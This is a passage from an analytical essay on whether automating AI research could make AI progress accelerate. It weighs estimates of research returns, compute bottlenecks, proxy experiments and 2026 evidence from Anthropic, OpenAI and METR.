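| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |

The ranges are 90% intervals for Ho and Whitfill and 95% intervals for the others. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, and it assumes that papers on language measure the research effort behind language models. That assumption is weak because language models also draw on research in other fields. For example, modern language models use residual connections, which let a layer add its output to a running total, an idea that owes much to computer vision.

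Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year and compute at 1.3, where a rate of 0.69 means doubling. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, its estimated share of research spending. Language models' efficiency grew at about 1.1, so

$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

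With staff as the only input, the same data give an $r$ of $1.1/0.85$, or about 1.3. Whether $r$ is above or below 1 can therefore depend on what the researcher counts as effort. This second measure also leaves out academic research, which laboratories draw on and which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise $r$.

The estimate for the efficiency of running models matches the growth equation best, because more efficient models let more AI researchers run on the same hardware. Tadepalli divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by a growth rate of 0.86 for research staff. Both numbers are rough, and the efficiency rate is much less certain. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than all the other inputs combined.

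Most of these estimates come from years when laboratories were also greatly increasing their training compute, and Chan and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the measured gains from software. Some improvements, including the transformer, help large models much more than small ones, so part of the measured gain might disappear if compute stopped growing. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and including them would raise $r$.

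Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies an $r$ above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for acceleration. The second judgement fits the data better because, although the central estimates lean towards acceleration, a reasonable change in method can reverse the result.

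### How fast would it accelerate?

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation if $r$ stays at Ho and Whitfill's values and nothing else slows progress. They use the averages across the three subfields, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. With these values, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by a factor of $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. After about 8.5 doublings, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

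The value of $\lambda$, 1.40, is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although one would expect them to duplicate some of each other's work. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, cites a value of about 0.4 for developers of the chess program Stockfish.

The ratio $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$. If $r$ stays at Chan and colleagues' 1.39 but $\lambda$ is 0.4, then $\beta$ is 0.29. The growth rate then rises by only 8% with each doubling, and a tenfold acceleration takes about four and a half years instead of 17 months. Governments and companies would have much more time to react.

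### How strong is the loop today?

All of this assumes full automation, which no laboratory has reached. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They break it into three links and multiply their strengths:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research effort} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1$$

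The estimated return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. At that return, progress keeps from fading only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

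The evidence for the middle link is poor. Engineers at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude models made them about four times as productive, after the models' scores had risen by 16 points. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate. At 9%, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by a little under half. They conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had.

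Their threshold is sensitive to the first link. They also list Anson Ho's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the reported 9%. Research inputs may also have grown faster, since OpenAI says the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. So the present loop is probably too weak, but the data don't rule out that it is already strong enough.

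### Feedback through hardware and money

A feedback loop that would fade in software alone can still accelerate if better AI also speeds up other kinds of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

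Two sectors can accelerate together even if neither could alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of software research by 0.8% and of chip research by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises the pace of chip research by 0.8% and of software research by 0.3%. Growth in a sector accelerates only if its pace of research rises by more than 1% for each 1% of improvement. A sector's own improvement raises its pace by only 0.8%, but if both sectors improve by 1%, each one's pace rises by 1.1% and growth accelerates in both.

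In a simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the point where its output becomes infinite, within six years. Real output can't be infinite, so the result means only that growth keeps accelerating until the model no longer applies.

This lowers the standard that software has to meet on its own, so a theory of training that left $r$ slightly below 1 could still be part of a larger loop that accelerates. In *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements. The loops also run at very different speeds, because a laboratory can use better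 software almost immediately, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

### What if the ideas run out?

Every estimate of $r$ is based on past data, and $r$ could fall. Chan and colleagues accept that it must eventually drop below 1 because computation has physical limits, and they say nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

Some limits are already easy to see. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already uses 50% of what the chip can do, so no discovery can more than double its speed. Improving one part of a system also helps less and less if the rest stays the same. Suppose training takes 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two processes, and a theory leads to three discoveries that each halve the compute the second process needs. The total falls to 75, then 62.5, then about 56. The first discovery cuts the total by 25% and the third by only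 10%, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

This is a particular problem for the "local theories" that Simon and colleagues recommend. A theory of the learning rate could become perfect and then yield no further gains. But other theories can then provide new ones, as they would have to for $\beta$ to stay low.

A second reply is that the loop can speed up progress a great deal before it fades. With Chan and colleagues' averages, but with $r$ staying above 1 for only five doublings, progress reaches almost four times today's pace after about 14 months. If each later doubling reduces growth by 13%, as in the first example, the pace returns to today's after roughly another 22 months. By then, software has made five and a half years of progress in three. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that such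 an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers the same objection for the whole economy and argues that weaker returns to research would not rule out explosive growth. But this argument depends on the cost of computation, so it is stronger for growth through more hardware than for growth through software alone.

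### What if some tasks resist automation?

Software progress can also stop speeding up because part of the research still needs people. If one tenth of the work needs people, they can all move to that tenth and do ten times as much of it. Research then can't go more than ten times as fast, however many AI systems do the rest.

That limit assumes that no kind of work can make up for another. Tadepalli gives a general formula for the highest possible research effort:

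$$S_{\max} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of human researchers, $\alpha$ is the share of tasks AI can do, and $\sigma$ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When $\sigma = 0$, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all. Tadepalli's main estimate of $\sigma$ is 0.61, taken from GATE.

| Share of tasks automated | Highest speed-up, $\sigma = 0$ | Highest speed-up, $\sigma = 0.61$ |
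|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

If $\sigma$ is 0.61, the human share of the work hardly matters once AI can do nine tenths of it, but if $\sigma$ is near 0, that share could limit the whole process. Researchers know so little about $\sigma$ that Tadepalli's simulations allow any value from 0 to 0.83.

AI progress can keep accelerating only if AI systems also keep taking over research tasks. Tadepalli estimates how fast they do this from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If long tasks are as common in AI research as in METR's tests, each doubling removes about 60% of the work that still needs people. Automation is fast enough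 for acceleration in 85% of the simulations, software efficiency is high enough in 56%, and both conditions hold in 49%. Tadepalli warns that these shares are not probabilities, because they depend on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. Both arguments follow from their assumptions, but the time-horizon estimate assumes that AI systems take over tasks in order of length. Theoretical work may not be automated in that order. A researcher might need only an afternoon to think of comparing networks of different widths, while AI systems that can finish month-long programming projects might still be unable to tell which questions are worth asking. If 2% of the work were of this kind and were never automated, research could go at most 50 times as fast with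 $\sigma = 0$. With $\sigma = 0.61$, the limit would be over 20,000 times, too high to matter.

### Can millions of researchers work at once?

The growth equation has no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel, and with enough of them it gives absurd results. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. If an AI system needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If they replaced 2,000 people and $\lambda = 0.8$, progress would become about 1,600 times as fast on the first day.

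Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many excellent researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Theoretical results can depend on earlier ones too. μP, for example, grew out of three years of Yang's work on random networks. AI theorists could test many approaches at once, but they couldn't use a result before somebody had proved it.

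Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* calls the effect a delay, which seems right. If later discoveries depend on earlier ones, a sudden increase in researchers achieves less than the equation predicts. The loop could still accelerate, but more gradually.

### Does any estimate measure theory?

None of these estimates separates theory from trial and error. Ho and Whitfill count a paper that proves a theorem the same as one that reports a lucky experiment. So knowing that $r$ is 1.5 would not show that theory had helped, or that automated theory would help more.

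If $r$ is already above 1, progress can compound without further contributions from theory, though better theory would make it faster. Theory is decisive only if $r$ would otherwise be below 1, and the improvement needed may then be small. If $r$ is 0.96, as implied by OpenAI's inputs, theory would have to reduce $\beta$ by just over 4% to bring $r$ above 1. If $r$ is 0.83, the chess estimate, the reduction would have to be about 17%.

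The gains from existing theory can't simply be added to those figures, because researchers estimate $r$ from a history that already includes scaling laws and μP. To raise them, automated theory would have to make discoveries easier than they were with existing theory. Research productivity in semiconductors fell despite excellent theory, which is a reason not to assume that automated theory would do this, but a weak one because there is no comparison group.

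A direct test would check whether progress per researcher declines more slowly in areas of AI research that have good theory than in areas that don't. The result would still be hard to interpret, because theorists tend to choose problems that are easy to analyse. Effects as small as 4% would also be impossible to detect with data in which the likely values of $r$ differ by a factor of three or more.

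## Could better theory make up for a shortage of computing power?

A laboratory can run more AI researchers as soon as its software gets more efficient, but more efficient software doesn't give it more chips. If researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work, a shortage of compute for experiments could slow research however many researchers there are. The growth equation doesn't include this possible limit, and neither do Tadepalli's simulations, about half of which met both conditions for acceleration. Theory might matter more here than anywhere else in the loop, because it could let researchers learn more from the same experiments.

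### How labour and compute combine

Economists often model two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let $L$ be research labour and $K$ experiment compute, and set both to 1 at today's level. With equal weights, together they produce a research effort of

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

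Here, the elasticity $\sigma$ measures how well labour and compute can replace each other. (In the previous section, it described how well automated tasks make up for tasks that need people.) If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, there is a limit to how much of a shortage extra labour can make up for.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula reduces to

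$$F = \frac{2KL}{K+L}$$

Ten times as much labour raises research effort from 1 to 1.82, and a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998, but research effort cannot exceed 2 however much labour is added.

If a theory doubled what researchers learn from each experiment, the effect would be the same as running twice as many experiments, so $K$ would effectively be 2 and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. With today's labour, the same theory would raise research effort by only a third, from 1 to 1.33. Theory of this kind would therefore help a laboratory with millions of AI researchers much more than one staffed by people.

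A laboratory could also raise $K$ without theory. As software gets more efficient, the laboratory needs fewer chips to run its AI researchers and can use the rest for experiments. If half its chips run researchers today, moving nearly all of those to experiments would nearly double $K$, but it could do this only once.

The ceiling depends heavily on $\sigma$:

| $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
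|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

The ceiling on research effort also depends on the weights. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a weight of $w$ on compute, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by $1/w$. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, an input's weight equals its share of the research budget. If compute takes 67% of the budget, the ceiling is about 1.5 times current research effort.

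Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100, and cites a $\sigma$ of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It gives several reasons to expect a higher $\sigma$ in AI research. The studies often covered periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They measured the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Long-run estimates also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because people eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful.

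These are good reasons to distrust an estimate from factories, but they don't establish one for AI. Forethought's guess that $\sigma$ is between about 0.83 and 1 relies partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

### Must experiments grow with the models?

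In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), two economists tried to measure $\sigma$ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If labour and compute are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. With $w$ for wages and $p$ for the price of compute, the model implies

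$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, so when wages rose by 10% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 28% more compute per employee. At that value there is no ceiling, and enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

But a laboratory may not care how much computing it can do in total. If only experiments close to the size of its largest model are informative, then what counts is how many of those it can run:

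$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

Here $K_{\text{research}}$ is experiment compute, $K_{\text{training}}$ is the compute for the largest training run, and $x$ measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from experiments with a thousandth of the compute, $x$ is 1,000. Training runs have grown faster than compute has become cheaper, so a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu used $E$ instead of $K$, their estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

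The data can't show which version is right. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would not by itself change the estimate of $\sigma$, but a ratio that changed over time could. The assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments except for changes in $x$. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The two figures divide the spending differently, but they show how little outsiders know about the ratio.

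The low estimate stayed near or below zero in every check Whitfill and Wu made, but the high one fell to 0.89, slightly below 1, when they calculated compute prices another way. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would still allow research effort to rise more than 300-fold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the results inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure what each team achieves.

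Much of the disagreement is about what happens when software becomes twice as efficient. Forethought argues that a laboratory can then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of $\sigma$. But Chan and colleagues note that if experiments must keep pace with the largest models, greater efficiency improves the experiments and the largest training run in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change.

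Forethought replies that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This reply is strong unless growing compute, rather than better ideas, produced much of the progress that researchers measured.

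If its hardware and the size of its largest training run are fixed, a laboratory can increase $E$ in two ways. It can move chips to experiments until it has no more to move, or it can raise $x$ by extrapolating from smaller experiments.

### What a proxy run saves

Suppose a laboratory follows the Chinchilla rule and trains larger models on proportionally more text. Compute then grows with the square of model size, so a proxy model with one-twentieth of the parameters needs only $1/20^2$, or 1/400, of the compute. The laboratory can therefore test 200 ideas on proxies with half the compute of one full-size run.

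If the best idea on the proxies is also good at full size, the laboratory needs one more run to use it, for a total of 1.5. But some proxy winners will fail. Suppose each idea near the top of the ranking has the same chance of working at full size, and the laboratory tries them in order until one does. On average it then needs one full run divided by that chance:

| Chance that a proxy winner works at full size | Full runs needed | Total compute, in full runs |
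|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.5 |

When the chance of success is 10%, the proxies account for less than 5% of the compute. Running them with a tenth of the compute would reduce the total only from 10.5 to 10.05, while a theory that raised the chance of success to 50% would reduce it to 2.5. Once proxies are this small, a laboratory gains much more from making them reliable than from making them smaller.

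These totals leave out the ideas that would help only a full-size model, which the proxies reject.

### Why small experiments mislead

Researchers have estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They trained small transformers with and without individual improvements, such as better optimizers and ways of encoding word positions. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer itself, gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together achieved only 7.9. Even with generous estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total gain at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

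They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, at several sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening gap to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, which was well below the largest budgets, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. Two changes that help more at larger scales, the switch to transformers and the move to Chinchilla's balance of model size and text, made up 88% of it. (That share is on a logarithmic scale, since the gains multiply.)

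The figures are uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The researchers also concede that better hyperparameters might have improved the LSTMs. But the two changes accounted for most of the gain even when the researchers varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25% in either direction. The study is good evidence that some of the most valuable ideas look modest in small tests, though its evidence for the size of the effect is weaker.

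Such an idea can even look harmful. Take an old design whose reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.08}$ with compute $C$, and a new one whose loss falls as $C^{-0.10}$. To match the old design, the new one needs $C'$, where

$$\frac{C}{C'} \propto C^{\,1-0.08/0.10} = C^{0.2}$$

Suppose the new design needs twice as much compute as the old one at proxy size. At full size, with 400 times the compute, its efficiency relative to the old design is higher by a factor of $400^{0.2}$, or 3.3, so it needs 40% less compute than the old design. A laboratory that relied on the proxy would already have rejected it.

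The laboratory could catch this by testing each idea at several sizes and comparing the slopes. Proxies with 1/40, 1/20 and 1/10 of the full model's parameters would together use about 1.3% of a full run's compute per idea, or 2.6 full runs for all 200. That is five times the compute of the single-size test, and the laboratory would still have to extrapolate the slope to a model ten times larger than its largest proxy. A theory that predicted which designs have a better exponent would save most of this effort, but theorists can't yet predict exponents reliably for realistic networks.

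If most gains depend on scale, an automated laboratory with fixed hardware would benefit less from new ideas and have more trouble finding them. The result also weakens Forethought's argument from history, since algorithmic progress may have looked steady partly because compute kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large transformers that share one design. Measured against LSTMs, the models' efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year, even though the design hasn't changed. It doesn't improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

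### Can researchers learn to extrapolate better?

Chan and colleagues reply that the methods of extrapolation can improve too. Engineers already use scaling laws and very small models to forecast some results, and more research could plausibly produce better forecasts. If AI systems did that research, the shortage of compute would become a problem for them to work on. Chan and colleagues also suggest that researchers could use methods that need less compute, or find algorithmic improvements that need no experiments.

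There is at least one recent example of such an improvement. Laboratories commonly compare data recipes (ways of selecting and mixing training text) by training the same small model on each with the same hyperparameters. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed that this apparently fair comparison can pick the wrong recipe. In one case, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of a dataset. The team that trains the large model will tune the hyperparameters to the data it receives, so the best recipe is the one that produces the best model after tuning.

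Their explanation starts from a single training step. If the learning rate is $\eta$, one step lowers the loss on new text by approximately

$$a\eta - b\eta^2$$

where $a$ measures how well the training data points the model in the right direction, and $b$ depends on curvature. Suppose $a = 3$ and $b = 100$ for recipe A, while $a = 2$ and $b = 50$ for recipe B:

| Learning rate | Improvement with A | Improvement with B |
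|---|---|---|
| 0.025 for both | 0.0125 | 0.0188 |
| Best rate for each | 0.0225 | 0.0200 |
| 0.001 for both | 0.0029 | 0.0020 |

At a shared rate of 0.025, B looks better, although A is better when each uses its best rate. At a very small rate, the squared term almost disappears and A looks better. With different values of $b$, the worse recipe could look better even at a very small rate, so this calculation suggests a method but doesn't prove that it works. Wang and colleagues proved that the method works for a simplified kind of network, in which training adjusts only the output layer, as long as the network is wide enough.

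The researchers tested the method on 23 data recipes, using a proxy with 125 million parameters and a target with 1 billion, which they tuned separately for each recipe. When they trained the proxy at a standard learning rate, its results ranked the recipes very differently from the target's. When they used a tiny learning rate, the correlation between the two rankings was above 0.95, where 1 means the same order. The improvement took no additional compute, and it helped with choosing data, which theorists have found especially hard to analyse. But the researchers drew on measurements as well as theory to develop the method, and the target was only eight times the size of the proxy and far smaller than leading models.

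A single improvement of this kind is a one-off gain. Whitfill and Wu point out that the value of $x$ makes no difference to whether an intelligence explosion happens if $x$ is fixed. It has to keep rising. Suppose AI researchers are so plentiful that near-frontier experiments are the only limit on research effort. In the growth equation, progress then keeps its pace only if each doubling of software multiplies $x$ by at least

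$$2^{\beta/\lambda} = 2^{1/r}$$

With the values behind Chan and colleagues' forecast, that is an increase of 65% per doubling, so after ten doublings $x$ would have to be about 150 times as large. A laboratory that can now extrapolate from experiments with a hundredth of the compute of its largest run would then have to extrapolate from experiments with a fifteen-thousandth. Faster progress would require $x$ to grow even faster.

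Yang's team tuned a version of GPT-3 using a proxy with 168 times fewer parameters, which shows that hyperparameter transfer can work over a large range of model sizes. However, they were choosing settings for a known design. Nobody has shown that small models can rank new architectures or data equally well over such a range, or that the range can keep growing. If automated theory could achieve that, it would do more for the feedback loop than reduce the number of trials, because it would remove a limit that adding more AI researchers cannot remove.

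### What theory would not remove

Even with a perfect forecast, a laboratory would still have to train the model. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If each new model has to finish training before it can help design the next, a laboratory can produce at most about four full-size generations a year, however good its theory is. It could speed up the cycle by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently to reach a given level of capability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

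There is also a limit to how much compute theory could save. On Epoch AI's figures, if OpenAI had needed no experiments or other research computing in 2024, it could have spent about ten times as much on final training runs. That is an upper bound, since some of the 90% not spent on final training runs went to synthetic data, which a laboratory would still need. The saving would also happen only once, though a theory that made experiments more informative could keep leading to new designs after that.

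Laboratories would still need full-size runs to check the theory. At four runs a year, ten tests would take two and a half years, and a rule that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. Researchers can collect evidence faster from past runs and medium-sized models, but this evidence can't show whether the rule still holds for a model larger than any before it.

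## Is AI research already accelerating, and does theory play a part?

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, and some publish measurements of this. Automation has risen steeply, and progress has probably sped up, at least at Anthropic. The measurements contain far less evidence about whether theory plays a part.

### How much of the work do AI systems do?

Chan and colleagues report that Claude's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But writing code is only part of building a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides that work into engineering and research, and puts writing code under engineering.

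In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends partly on those models' judgement. The futurist Ramez Naam points out in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the same graph shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks, but completing none without people.

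In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

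Naam reads the same data more pessimistically. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimates that they succeed unaided 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that this length had changed little by July. METR, using its own coding tasks, had estimated three hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

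Small failure rates add up over long projects. An agent that gets each quarter-hour step right 86% of the time would get through all 32 steps of an eight-hour day less than 1% of the time, if its errors were independent and it never corrected them. But agents do correct some errors, and OpenAI's data include four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished without help, so Naam's 15 minutes isn't a hard limit.

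The flat trend is also weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers may intervene because they changed the request rather than because the agent was failing. They may also give better agents harder tasks of the same length, which would hide an improvement. OpenAI says that overall success rates generally rose from January to July. Naam concedes that METR's tasks aren't directly comparable. His data do show that in mid-2026 people were still directing the agents and stepping in when they failed, regardless of benchmark results.

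### Has progress sped up?

On the public evidence, the last clear acceleration came before most of this automation. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). It has since risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, including the rise to the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Todd judged in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

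Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, built mostly from internal benchmarks. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, according to notes by hugobowne. In April 2026, its growth rates depended heavily on where Anthropic split the trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a split at Claude Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 with a split at Opus 4.6, the next version. Very few models came after the second split, so one unusually good model could account for most of the difference.

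Later estimates were closer together. In the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself.) In the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, the estimate was 1.7 times.

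On 5 November METR published the most thorough outside study so far, after working with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and conducting about 15 interviews. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

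METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.7$ times its old level, which is compatible with the Opus 5.5 finding. At the top of the confidence interval, the same share would give 2.4 times. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

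Epoch's steady trend doesn't contradict this. Epoch tracks the best released model from any company, while METR tracked one company and included three unreleased models from July to October. Anthropic's models could also have improved faster because the company was catching up with its rivals, which wouldn't speed up the frontier. thezvi accepts that the released models alone could show one jump, at Mythos Preview, and no other change in pace.

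METR's result should be treated with caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate the improvement in other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic, concluding in May that one of the company's reports did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed very little risk (METR, 2026).

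Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

A modest acceleration at Anthropic therefore looks likely. Whether the whole field has accelerated since 2024 is still unclear.

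### Why can automation rise faster than progress?

If AI speeds up one part of the work, the slower parts limit the overall pace. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

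The amount of code is also a poor measure of the amount of research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. If research output grew only as the cube root of code, research output would have doubled. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models, and in all of them, coding agents alone made each researcher more than twice as productive. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

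Nobody knows how to convert a researcher's productivity into the pace of progress. Anthropic judged that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain that its staff had reported in a March poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if researchers simply worked about five times as fast, progress would already double. Suppose that the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity:

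| Productivity gain | Pace of progress, Anthropic's conversion | Pace of progress, Redwood's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 1.6 times | 2.9 times |

In October, staff reported a productivity gain of 12 times from Anthropic's best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. If AI has raised the pace of research to 1.7 times, as METR estimates, the true productivity gain would be about 17 times on Anthropic's conversion and 3.4 times on Redwood's. Staff are more likely to exaggerate their gains than to understate them, so Redwood's conversion fits METR's estimate better.

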